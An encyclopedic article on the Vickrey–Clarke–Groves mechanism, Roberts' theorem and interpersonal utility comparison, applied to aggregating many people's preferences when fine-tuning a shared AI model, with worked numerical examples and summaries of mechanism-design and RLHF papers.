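# Roberts' theorem, quasilinear utility and the limits of VCG for aggregating human preferences into AI objectives

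## The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism and quasilinear utility

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure in which a group picks one option for everybody and charges its members so that none of them can gain by lying about what they want. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published its parts in 1961, 1971 and 1973. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and pursue their own ends. Its usual applications are auctions and public works such as bridges. Researchers have lately applied it to the training of AI systems, because the many people who share a system, like those who share a bridge, all get the same one.

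### Several people, one assistant

Suppose a developer trains one assistant for a group of users. Some want it to refuse anything doubtful, others want it to help with nearly everything, and the developer wants to choose the behavior that does the most good in total, counting how much each person cares. Only the users know how much they care. If the developer asks them and adds up the answers, anyone who exaggerates pulls the result their way, and once everybody exaggerates, the totals mean very little.

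A few definitions make the problem precise. An *alternative* is one of the options among which the group chooses, here one way of training the assistant. A person's *value* for an alternative is what it is worth to that person in money. A ranking of the alternatives shows only that someone prefers one to another; money, as Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, puts it, is a yardstick for "by how much", and it has the further advantage that people can hand it over. If the group chooses alternative *a* and person *i* pays *pᵢ*, then person *i* has *quasilinear utility* when

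*uᵢ* = *vᵢ*(*a*) − *pᵢ*,

where *vᵢ*(*a*) is the person's value for *a*. A dollar therefore matters equally whatever the group chooses and however much the person has already paid. (The values themselves may still be larger for richer people, who can spare more dollars.) Finally, a rule is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Papers also call such a rule truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

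### The choice rule and the charge

The VCG mechanism adds up the reported values for each alternative and picks the alternative *a*\* with the highest total. To find the charge, write *Oᵢ*(*a*) for the sum of the values that everybody except person *i* reports for *a*. Let *bᵢ* be the alternative that makes this sum largest, in other words the one the others would have got if person *i* had stayed away. Person *i* pays

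*pᵢ* = *Oᵢ*(*bᵢ*) − *Oᵢ*(*a*\*),

which is the loss that person *i*'s report causes the others. A report that leaves the outcome as it would otherwise have been costs nothing. When the alternatives are the possible winners of a single item, the formula reduces to Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Take three people and three possible assistants, with these values in dollars:

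| | Cautious | Balanced | Permissive | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 9 |

The balanced assistant wins with a total value of 15. Without person 1, the other two would have chosen the permissive assistant, which is worth 13 to them. The balanced one is worth 9 to them, so person 1 pays the difference of 4. Without person 2, the cautious assistant would have won with 12 against 10 for the balanced one, so person 2 pays 2. The outcome would be the same without person 3, who therefore pays nothing.

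Person 1 would much prefer the cautious assistant, and can get it by reporting a value of 14 instead of 10. The total for cautious rises to 16 and it wins. But the other two now have an assistant worth 2 to them in total, when they could have had one worth 13, so person 1 pays 11 and their utility falls from 2 to −1. Without payments, the same lie would have raised it from 6 to 10.

Nisan's proof that this always happens takes only a few lines. Fix the others' reports, honest or not. If the outcome is *a*, person *i*'s utility is *vᵢ*(*a*) minus the charge, and this regroups as

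[*vᵢ*(*a*) + *Oᵢ*(*a*)] − *Oᵢ*(*bᵢ*).

Person *i*'s report cannot affect the last term. The bracket is the sum of person *i*'s true value and the others' reported values, which is the total the mechanism maximizes when person *i* is honest. A lie therefore either leaves the outcome unchanged or moves it to an alternative where the bracket is no larger. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best reply to every possible set of reports from the others.

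The regrouping depends on quasilinear utility. The others' dollar values enter person *i*'s utility one for one, through the charge. If a dollar's weight varied with the outcome or with the sum already paid, the expression in brackets would no longer represent what person *i* cares about.

Equivalently, the reports of persons 2 and 3 set the prices person 1 faces: 11 dollars for cautious, 4 for balanced and nothing for permissive. At those prices, balanced leaves person 1 with the most value after payment, and an honest report selects it. According to *Mechanisms with Payments*, a set of university lecture notes, every strategyproof rule with payments offers each person prices that depend only on the others' reports, and chooses an outcome that gives every person the most value after payment at the prices they face.

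### Where the money goes

The developer in the example collects 6 dollars, a large share of the 15 dollars the assistant is worth to the group. Returning the money in equal refunds of 2 dollars would give people a reason to misreport, because each person's refund would grow with the charges on the others. For example, person 3, who pays nothing, can report (4, 4, 7) instead of the true (2, 4, 6). The totals become 14, 15 and 14, so balanced still wins and person 3 still pays nothing, but the charges on persons 1 and 2 rise to 5 and 4 dollars. The developer now collects 9 dollars, and person 3's refund rises from 2 dollars to 3.

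A refund preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if a person's own report cannot affect it. Rules that choose the highest total and adjust the VCG charge by such an amount are called Groves mechanisms. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that these are the only rules that give everyone a dominant strategy and lead to Pareto optima (outcomes that no change could improve for one person without hurting another). *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) states a related result, the Green–Laffont theorem, which shows that no rule for people with quasilinear utility can be strategyproof, choose the highest total and balance its budget if the range of possible values is rich enough.

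A well-known scheme for returning the money gives each of the *n* participants 1/*n* of the smallest sum that the mechanism could have collected given the others' reports. It returns a great deal in an auction of a single item, but nothing in the choice of an assistant. Whatever the others report, person 1 could have put such an enormous value on the alternative the others already favor that no single report would change the outcome. Nobody would then pay, so the smallest possible sum is always zero. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) cites a general result of this kind by Hervé Moulin from 1986. When a group chooses among finitely many alternatives that cost nothing to carry out, no Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit leaves the group at least as well off as VCG in every case and better off in some.

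Moulin's result leaves room for rules that do worse than VCG in some cases and much better in others. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) settled a question open since 2012 for the simplest public decision, whether to build one project. Guo showed that strategyproof refunds can make the share of welfare lost in the worst case tend to zero as the group grows. The bound on this loss shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log log *n*, and for a billion people log log *n* is only about 3. The result also covers only two options, and there are many ways to train a model.

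The remaining option is to give the money to somebody outside the group. A developer could keep it, but would then earn the most where its users' reports impose the greatest losses on one another. The money could also go to a charity, as long as the participants do not care about that charity. As the group whose values the AI is meant to reflect grows, fewer outsiders remain to receive the money.

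### VCG for fine-tuning a language model

The most direct application of VCG to AI is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. The training usually uses a reward model, a function that scores outputs to represent someone's preferences. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes one large language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city. A revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

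Each group reports two things, its reward model and its size *wᵢ*. The alternatives are all the models that training could produce. A member's value for a model is the average reward of its responses: the reward of each possible response times the probability that the model gives it, summed over all responses. The company then trains the model *θ* that maximizes

Σ *wᵢvᵢ*(*θ*) − *D*(*θ*, *θ*₀),

the total value to all members minus a penalty *D* that grows as the model moves away from the initial model *θ*₀. Penalties of this sort are standard in RLHF. A group's utility is *wᵢvᵢ*(*θ*) − *pᵢ*, so the paper assumes quasilinear utility from the start.

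Without charges, a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The reward models have a fixed scale (the rewards must add up to 1, or the highest must equal 1), so a group cannot multiply all its rewards by ten, but it can exaggerate the differences between them. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group gives at least two responses different rewards and gives even its least favorite more than zero, it has a false report that serves it better than the truth, whatever the other groups report. The group lowers the reward for its least favorite response and, if rewards must add up to 1, also raises the reward for its favorite. Training then shifts probability accordingly. A second theorem covers groups whose lowest reward is already zero, but it requires a smooth penalty and a further condition, which Sun and colleagues argue nearly always holds.

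The ordinary VCG charge does not quite fit this setting, because the penalty *D* is nobody's value. The remedy is to count it with the others. Let *Aᵢ*(*θ*) be the total value of *θ* to all groups except *i*, minus the penalty. Group *i* then pays

*pᵢ* = *Aᵢ*(model trained without group *i*) − *Aᵢ*(model trained with everyone).

The proof above also works with *Aᵢ* in place of *Oᵢ*. Reporting both the reward model and the size honestly is a dominant strategy, no charge is negative, and no honest group has negative utility. Since the penalty is a fixed number for each model, the training rule is an affine maximizer, which picks the alternative with the highest weighted sum of values plus a constant specific to that alternative. The construction requires the objective to be a sum, so it does not cover training that maximizes the product of the groups' values, or MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes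 the value for the worst-off group.

Computing the charges takes one extra training run per group, because each group's payment depends on the model that the company would have trained without that group. With twenty groups, the company needs twenty-one runs. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The company can use the checkpoints it already saves during the main run in place of the missing models. This requires no further training, but a group's own report influences those checkpoints, so the rule is no longer strictly strategyproof. Alternatively, the company can train without each group and stop early. This keeps the rule strategyproof but may produce negative charges, in which case the company would have to pay its customers.

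Sun and colleagues introduce their scheme as a way of sharing the training cost, but their payment formula doesn't include that cost. It charges each group for the harm it causes other groups, and the total may be more or less than the cost of training. Adding a flat fee would not give any group a reason to misreport. But they also prove that, in some cases where the training rule responds continuously to the reports, a strategyproof charge that never leaves an honest group with negative utility can be at most slightly above the VCG charge. A company that adds a flat fee must therefore accept that some honest groups may lose by taking part.

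Real reward models are noisy, and a group might try to exploit the noise. Suppose that the rewards used in training differ from the reported ones by at most *ε* on every response. Then group *i* can gain at most 2*wᵢε* by misreporting its reward model, because an error of *ε* changes a member's value for any model by at most *ε*, and the argument counts this error twice for each of the *wᵢ* members. With *ε* = 0.01 and a top reward of 1, a group of 100 people could gain at most 2, while its total value could reach 100. Such a small gain may not justify the effort of working out a good lie. However, *ε* must cover the largest error on any response, and a reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs may be badly wrong on strange ones.

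Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023 that is now long outdated. In one task, the first group wanted a harmless assistant and the second a humorous one. In the other, summarizing Reddit posts, one group cared about faithfulness and the other about general quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save the computation of retraining for every report, they trained one model on each reward model, blended the two trained models in various proportions, and used the rule to choose among the blends.

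The first lie they tried was to overstate the group's size, which takes no knowledge of anyone else. The second was to report one's own reward model with part of the other group's subtracted, which takes some idea of where the two conflict. Both lies raised the lying group's value, but in every setting the charge rose enough that the group did best by reporting honestly. In a further simulation, three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, respectively. When the first group was honest, it got a value of 1.05 and a utility of 0.43. When it claimed twice its size, its value rose to 3.54, but its utility fell to −1.83, and the total value to all three groups fell from 6.94 to 4.68.

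Honest reporting won, as the theorem guarantees whenever the rule finds the best model in a fixed set. The more informative finding is how much a group gains from a crude lie when there is no charge, and how much that lie harms everyone else. Nobody in these experiments chose a report or paid a charge, so they offer no evidence on whether real groups would behave as the theory predicts.

They also don't bear on the assumption of quasilinear utility, which is built into how the experiments compute utility. A charge of 0.5 cancels a reward of 0.5 for every member of every group. Someone has to set this exchange rate between reward and money, and people who only judge which of two outputs is better never reveal it.

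### Charges computed from comparisons

The same gap appears in a more recent attempt to do without numerical reports, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025). A planner asks each person *K* questions of the form "would you rather have this or that?", estimates the person's costs from the answers, and computes VCG payments from the estimates. Here the planner pays the participants for the costs they bear. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks the better option more reliably the more the two options differ in utility. Costs are a weighted sum of known features, and the planner chooses questions to learn the weights quickly.

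The result is approximately strategyproof. With high probability, the most a person can gain by answering falsely is below a limit that shrinks roughly as 1/√*K*, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves that limit. Landolt and colleagues tested this on simulated households that shift their heating and cooling to help balance an electricity grid, not on language models. After 1,000 questions, the largest gain from any distortion they tried was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid each household its estimated cost.

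RLHF also collects comparisons, so this design is closer to existing practice than one in which groups submit finished reward models. But the Bradley–Terry model has a parameter *β* for how consistently a person answers, and Landolt and colleagues assume it is known and set it to 1 for everyone. Because the options carry equal payments during the questioning, the planner can infer only *β* times the cost from the answers. The planner therefore can't distinguish a person who answers very consistently from one who has a lot at stake, and would treat them the same when weighing costs and setting payments.

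## Roberts' theorem and the comparison of utility between people

The VCG mechanism picks the alternative with the highest total value. A developer might prefer another rule, such as one that protects whoever is worst off, and hope that different payments would keep people honest. Economists call a choice rule *implementable* if some scheme of payments makes it strategyproof. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that, with three or more alternatives and no restrictions on the values people may hold, the only implementable rules are weighted versions of VCG.

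### The theorem and its payments

Roberts assumes that everyone has quasilinear utility and that the group chooses from a finite set of at least three alternatives, each of which wins for some reports. The domain is also unrestricted, meaning that a person may assign any values whatever to the alternatives. Under these conditions every implementable rule is an affine maximizer. There are weights *wᵢ* ≥ 0, not all zero, and a constant *c*(*a*) for each alternative, such that the rule always picks an alternative that maximizes

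*w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + … + *wₙvₙ*(*a*) + *c*(*a*).

The weights and constants cannot depend on what anyone reports. VCG sets every weight to 1 and every constant to 0. A dictatorship, under which one fixed person's favorite always wins, gives that person all the weight. The constants can represent considerations that nobody's values include. In the fine-tuning scheme of Sun and colleagues, they contain the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012) suggest in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* that they could represent the welfare of future generations.

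The payments generalize the VCG charge. Write *Aᵢ*(*a*) for the expression above without person *i*'s term, and let *bᵢ* be the alternative that maximizes it. If the rule picks *a*\*, a person with positive weight pays

*pᵢ* = [*Aᵢ*(*bᵢ*) − *Aᵢ*(*a*\*)] / *wᵢ*.

Multiplying person *i*'s utility by *wᵢ* gives the weighted total minus a term that person *i* cannot influence, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as under VCG. The payment is divided by *wᵢ*, so a person with weight 2 pays half as much as a person with weight 1 for imposing the same weighted loss on the others.

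### From prices to weights

The first half of the proof uses the fact that the prices each person faces under a strategyproof rule depend only on the others' reports. Suppose one person's values change, everyone else's reports stay the same, and the choice moves from *a* to *b*. The person still faces the same prices. They did at least as well with *a* at their old values and do at least as well with *b* at their new ones, so their value for *a* cannot have risen relative to their value for *b*.

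Now let *a* be the chosen alternative, and suppose everyone's values change so that each person's value for *a* rises relative to their value for every other alternative. If the changes happen one person at a time, *a* stays chosen after each step, so it is still chosen at the end. Roberts called this property *positive association of differences*.

The second half derives the weights from this property. Dobzinski and Nisan (2009), in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' argument somewhat "magical", and Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, made it easier to follow. Carbajal and colleagues give a geometric version of one of those proofs. For two alternatives *x* and *y*, each person's lead of *x* over *y* is *vᵢ*(*x*) − *vᵢ*(*y*), and these *n* numbers are a point in *n*-dimensional space. Since people may hold any values, we can lower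 their values for every other alternative until only *x* or *y* can win, and then mark the region of points where *x* wins.

The third alternative, *z*, relates these regions to one another, because if one list of leads is enough for *x* to beat *y*, and another is enough for *y* to beat *z*, then their sum is enough for *x* to beat *z*. So the regions for all pairs have the same shape and differ only by a shift, which gives the constants. The common region is also convex, and together with its mirror image it fills the whole space apart from the boundary between them, so that boundary must be flat. Its equation is *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *wₙdₙ* = 0, where *dᵢ* is person *i*'s lead after the shift, and the coefficients are the weights. No weight can be negative, because a larger lead for everyone never hurts *x*.

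With only two alternatives, there is no third to link comparisons through, so the boundary between choosing one and choosing the other need not be linear. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof without any payments, but it is not an affine maximizer because it ignores how much people care. Marchant and Mishra identify the conditions that, added to positive association of differences, recover affine maximizers in this case. A developer choosing between two candidate models therefore has far more freedom in how to aggregate preferences than one choosing among three.

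### Ties and neutrality

Roberts also asserted the converse, that every affine maximizer is implementable, which is not quite true. Carbajal and colleagues give a counterexample with two people. The rule picks person 1's favorite alternative and breaks ties by choosing the one person 2 likes least. It maximizes a weighted sum with weights 1 and 0, but person 2 has an incentive to lie that no payments can remove. The solution is to require that whenever the people with positive weight leave a tie, the rule that breaks it using the others' reports must itself be implementable. If that rule can still reach three or more alternatives, it must also be an affine maximizer, and the same requirement applies to its ties. Carbajal and colleagues call the result a lexicographic affine maximizer. Rozenshtrum had found the same problem and solution in a 1999 master's thesis. The problem doesn't arise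 if everyone has positive weight.

An affine maximizer reduces to VCG under two symmetry conditions. The first, *neutrality*, requires the rule to treat all alternatives alike, which removes the constants. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) gives the example of a city planner who has no preference of their own between an opera house, a school and a park. The second condition requires the rule to treat all people alike, which makes the weights equal. The rule then maximizes total value. Neutrality is a strong requirement in AI training, where developers usually favor models close to the one they started from.

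### Helping the worst-off

One rule picks the alternative that gives the worst-off person the highest value. The pairs below show the values of person 1 and person 2.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 3) | (2, 10) | (0, 0) | *a* |
| After | (8, 3) | (6, 9) | (0, −1) | *b* |

Person 1's value rises by 5 for *a* and by 4 for *b*, and doesn't change for *c*. Person 2's value doesn't change for *a* and falls by 1 for each of *b* and *c*. So *a* has risen relative to both *b* and *c* for both people, and an implementable rule would have to keep choosing it. This rule switches to *b*, so no payments can make it strategyproof.

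Changing only person 1's values shows why no prices work for this rule. Person 2's values stay at the original 3, 10 and 0. When person 1's values for *a* and *b* are 3 and 2, the rule picks *a*, so *a* can cost person 1 at most 1 more than *b*. When they are 8 and 6, the rule picks *b*, so *a* must cost person 1 at least 2 more than *b*. But person 2's report is the same in both cases, so person 1's prices must be the same too, and they can't meet both conditions.

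The rule switches because *b* no longer leaves person 1 badly off. The rule depends on how well off people are, whereas prices can depend only on how much more a person values one alternative than another. Adding 100 to all of someone's values does not change which alternative they would choose at given prices. A developer can still favor disadvantaged people by giving them larger weights, but only after identifying them by some means other than their reports.

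### When the domain is restricted

The scope of Roberts' theorem depends on whether people can place any values on the outcomes. Bidders in an auction usually can't, because someone who cares only about their own goods puts the same value on every outcome that gives them the same goods. Mishra and Sen point out that auctions admit implementable rules other than affine maximizers. Opinions about how an AI should treat everyone aren't restricted in this way, because a person can care about any feature of a shared assistant, including how it behaves toward strangers, and can rank the alternatives in any order.

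The set of possible models is infinite because their parameters vary continuously, but this matters little. Carbajal and colleagues prove the theorem for compact infinite sets of alternatives when people may hold any continuous values, so that very similar models have similar values. They also show that it holds on much narrower domains, such as one with at least five alternatives where each person rates two or more as worthless and gives the rest any positive values.

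Roberts' theorem can fail when people's values are bounded. Mishra and Sen describe a rule for two people whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from the total for *a* and then picks the option with the highest total, except that it always picks *c* when person 1 values *c* at least 0.5 more than *b* and person 2 values *c* at least 0.5 less than *b*. It can therefore pick *c* when *b* has the higher total. The rule isn't an affine maximizer, yet payments exist that make it strategyproof. However, it isn't neutral, and Mishra and Sen prove that a neutral implementable rule must maximize a weighted sum of people's values even when those values lie in a bounded open interval.

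Neither result covers normalized reward models, like those in the scheme of Sun and colleagues, because a fixed total or maximum keeps the rewards from varying independently. Roberts' theorem therefore does not determine which training rules are implementable for these models. Sun and colleagues point instead to cycle monotonicity, a condition on every closed loop of possible reports. This condition is necessary and sufficient for implementability on any domain, but it is hard to check.

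Even so, normalization does not fix the worst-off rule. Suppose a company must choose among three fixed responses, and person 2's rewards for them are 0.3, 1 and 0. If person 1's rewards change from (0.3, 0.2, 1) to (0.8, 0.6, 1), the rule switches from the first response to the second, even though person 1's preference for the first over the second has doubled. The prices conflict in the same way as before.

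Another restriction that could be useful to developers is that each person's value for a model is the sum of separate values for issues such as its medical answers and its tone. Each issue can then have its own weights on people. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017) prove that on such domains a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must maximize a weighted sum issue by issue. Doctors could then count for more on medical answers but no more than anyone else on tone.

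### Where the weights come from

Roberts' theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets, and honest reports cannot determine it either. The table shows five ways of adding up the same opinions for the three people and three assistants in the VCG example.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar values as reported | 12 | **15** | 13 |
| Person 1 richer, all dollar values doubled | **22** | 21 | 13 |
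| Person 3 given a weight of 3 | 16 | 23 | **25** |
| Each person's highest value scaled to 1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | **2.00** |
| Each person's values scaled to add up to 1 | 0.79 | **1.13** | 1.08 |

In the second row, person 1 has become rich enough to offer twice as many dollars for everything. The choice moves from balanced to cautious, although nobody cares any more or less. *Mechanisms with Payments* remarks that quasilinear utility makes utilities comparable across people. This is true in the sense that everyone's utility is measured in dollars, but a dollar may mean much less to person 1 than to person 3. The developer could correct for this by halving person 1's weight, but would need evidence about person 1's wealth that person 1 could not manipulate.

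The last two rows show that scaling everyone's rewards is also a way of choosing weights. Setting each person's maximum to 1 divides their values by 10, 7 and 6, and permissive wins. Setting each person's sum to 1 divides them by 16, 12 and 12, and balanced wins. The first method treats everyone's favorite as equally good for them, and the second gives everyone the same total to spread over the alternatives. Neither choice follows from the data, so a developer who uses either method is judging how much one person's gain counts against another's.

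The scaling factors also depend on people's own reports, which the weights of an affine maximizer cannot do. If people's true values are the dollar values, and these can be any positive numbers, then by Mishra and Sen's theorem no payments can make either method strategyproof. Sun and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that the scaled rewards are the true values.

Rescaling still has a practical use. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, points out that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so pooling their scores mixes scoring habits with real differences in reward. Rescaling can remove the effect of these habits, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

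### Can anyone compare utilities?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so such comparisons had no place in economic science. This doubt has persisted, though it is hard to accept in full. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, cites Amartya Sen's example that few would hesitate to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. Roberts thinks it is easy enough to understand that one person is better off than another, but harder to make sense of "three times as well off".

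John Harsanyi made the best-known case for comparison in 1955. He argued that people compare one another's gains all the time by imagining themselves in another person's situation with that person's tastes. If two people are alike in everything we can observe, he argued, we have no reason to suppose that they differ in what they feel. Harsanyi also proved a theorem that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify adding up utilities when aligning language models. Suppose that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences obey them too, treat people symmetrically, and are indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities.

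The theorem is a good argument for adding people's utilities, but it does not determine the scale for each person's utility. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves their choices among lotteries unchanged but can change which alternative has the highest sum. Treating people symmetrically therefore has a definite meaning only after somebody has put their utilities on a common scale.

Roberts' 1980 work and related results from the same years show that the possible rules for combining people's utilities depend heavily on how utility can be compared between people. There are no payments, and the utilities are assumed to be known. The rule must rank the alternatives whatever the utilities are, compare any two using only people's utilities for those two, follow unanimous preferences, and have no dictator.

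| What one can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gains and losses only | Weighted sums, or the plain sum if the rule treats people alike |
| Levels of well-being only | The utility of a single person, selected by identity or by rank; the worst-off person, if the rule treats people alike and gives some priority to those with less |
| Both | A wider class, but none whose concern about inequality grows as inequality does |

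Roberts illustrates the last row with a two-person example. If a rule ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally, it must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12) and (6, 18), because rescaling everyone's utility in the same way doesn't change any comparison of gains or levels.

Mishra and Sen's proof explains why the second row has the same form as Roberts' theorem on payments. In the proof, a neutral implementable rule generates a ranking of lists of values, with one value per person. The ranking of two lists does not change when the same amount is added to a person's value in both, so only gains and losses matter. A developer who uses payments is therefore limited to the rules in the second row and can't use the worst-off rule, which is in the third.

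Weighing some people's gains against others' losses also requires knowing their relative sizes, not just which is larger. Person 1 may gain more than either person 2 or person 3 loses, but less than the two lose together. Roberts proves that a rule that uses only the ranking of gains and losses between the two alternatives being compared must give equal weight to two people and none to anyone else.

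A developer also cannot easily let the public decide how to compare people's gains, because people will disagree and someone has to merge their judgments. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) shows that if these judgments cover only levels and differences of utility, then under mild conditions the merged comparison must match that of one fixed person.

### What comparisons between outputs leave out

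The pairwise choices that RLHF collects carry less information than dollar values or scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost as a result. They too assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with consistency *β*. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

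If each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) · (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)),

which is about 2.5 for *β* = 5. The proof uses a passionate minority. Let 11.2% of users get a utility of 1 from response *a* and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 88.8% get 0 from *a* and 0.05 from each of the others. The average utility of *a* is then about 0.112, and that of every other response about 0.044. But the minority chooses *a* almost always and the majority rejects it only slightly more than half the time, so *a* wins half of its comparisons. So does every other response. With many responses to choose from, a method that sees only these results can do no better than guess.

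Many answers from the same user would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant. But common methods do not use this information, and the bound still applies to them when users answer several questions. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, attains the bound. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with *β* when training must stay close to the initial model.

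Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same response. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model respond differently to possibly overlapping groups of users, and obtain the same bound for every group at once. The bound can't be improved in general, but the distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favorite response that the model is allowed to give. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

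Both papers assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that *β* is the same for all users. These assumptions already compare utility between users. A user with ten times as much at stake as anyone else fits on the scale only if everyone else's utilities are shrunk to a tenth of it, and one comparison per user is not enough to identify that user.

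## Choosing without payments or without quasilinear utility

Under Roberts' theorem, a developer who can charge people can choose from a family of strategyproof rules, one for every set of weights and constants. Without charges, nearly all of these rules stop being strategyproof.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When people rank the alternatives and pay nothing, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, provided that at least three alternatives can win, people may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help, because Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem that covers any kind of report.

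The proof is short for two people. Without payments, others' reports determine only which alternatives are available to a person, not their prices. Economists call these alternatives the person's menu, and a strategyproof rule must give each person their favorite from their menu.

Let *x* be person 1's favorite. Person 2's menu depends only on *x*, since person 1 could otherwise keep alternatives off the menu by misreporting the rest of the ranking. The menu contains *x*, because *x* has to win when both people want it most. Now suppose the menu also contains *y* but not *z*. If person 1 ranks *z* above *y*, and person 2 wants *z* most and *y* next, person 2 gets *y*. Person 1 could then do better by also claiming to want *z* most, since *z* would then win. So the menu must be either *x* alone or every alternative. A similar argument shows that the same case must hold for every *x*. If the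 menu is always *x* alone, person 1 is a dictator, and if it is always every alternative, person 2 is.

### Rules that use chance

A developer could also let chance decide part of the outcome. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over rules of two simpler kinds. A *unilateral* rule lets only one person affect the outcome, and a *duple* rule confines the outcome to two fixed alternatives. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis from rankings to any finite set of possible reports.

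If the rule must also never pick an alternative when everyone prefers another, only lotteries over dictatorships remain. In the three-person example, drawing one person at random and following their wishes selects the cautious assistant with probability 1/3 and the permissive one with probability 2/3. The average total value is 12.67 dollars. The balanced assistant would give 15 dollars but is never chosen. A lottery over duple rules, in which the developer draws two of the three assistants at random and takes a majority vote between them, selects the balanced assistant a third of the time and raises the average to 13.67 dollars.

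Random dictatorship can be worse for everybody than a compromise. If two people want opposite things, and a compromise is worth 90 percent as much to each as their own favorite, picking one of them at random to decide gives each only 50 percent on average. Gibbard proved that the only strategyproof rules that avoid all such losses have one fixed dictator.

### Objections to payment

Given these results, a developer needs a good reason to do without payments. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call payments "often impractical". A developer would have to bill people in many countries for answering a few questions, and the total charge would be unknown until everyone had answered. A widely used model also affects children and people with no money to spare. Even if everyone could pay, many would object to charging for influence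 over an AI's values, as they would to charging for votes. Measuring preferences in dollars also gives the rich more say.

Labelers usually receive wages, so a developer could deduct the charge from a bonus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to older schemes that pay people for honest answers when nobody can check the truth, by comparing their answers with other people's. These payments would have to outweigh whatever a labeler gains by swaying the model. Neither approach helps with people who are affected by the model but don't label data for it.

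A developer could also charge people in usage credits, waiting time or points instead of cash. But VCG needs a currency whose value to a person doesn't depend on which outcome is chosen or how much they pay, and even money doesn't always meet this requirement.

### When money runs short

In the three-person example, if person 1 reports honestly, the balanced assistant wins and person 1 owes 4 dollars. Suppose person 1 has only 3 dollars and can't pay. If person 1 reports no value above 3 dollars, the totals become 5, 12 and 13, so the permissive assistant wins and person 1 owes nothing. Person 1 does better by understating as long as they would rather get an assistant they consider worthless than default, but the total value falls from 15 to 13.

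Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, determined how far utility can depart from the quasilinear form before rules like VCG fail. They define a person's willingness to pay for an alternative, *p*(*a*), as the price at which it is exactly as good as getting their least favorite for free. Write *uₐ*(*z*) for the person's utility when *a* wins and they pay *z*. The person is of *parallel type* if, whenever *a* is at least as good as *b* with both free,

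*uₐ*(*z* + *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*)) = *u_b*(*z*) for every *z* between 0 and *p*(*b*).

In words, the extra amount a person would pay for *a* over *b* stays the same however much *b* costs them. Quasilinear utility has this property, and so does the square root of value minus payment, under which each dollar matters more the worse off a person is. With this utility, person 1 would still pay 4 dollars more for cautious than for balanced at any price in the range. VCG works for all parallel types, not only quasilinear ones, if willingness to pay replaces value. Ma and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to parallel types in the same way, for mechanisms that never pay people and never leave an honest person worse off than if they got their least favorite alternative for free.

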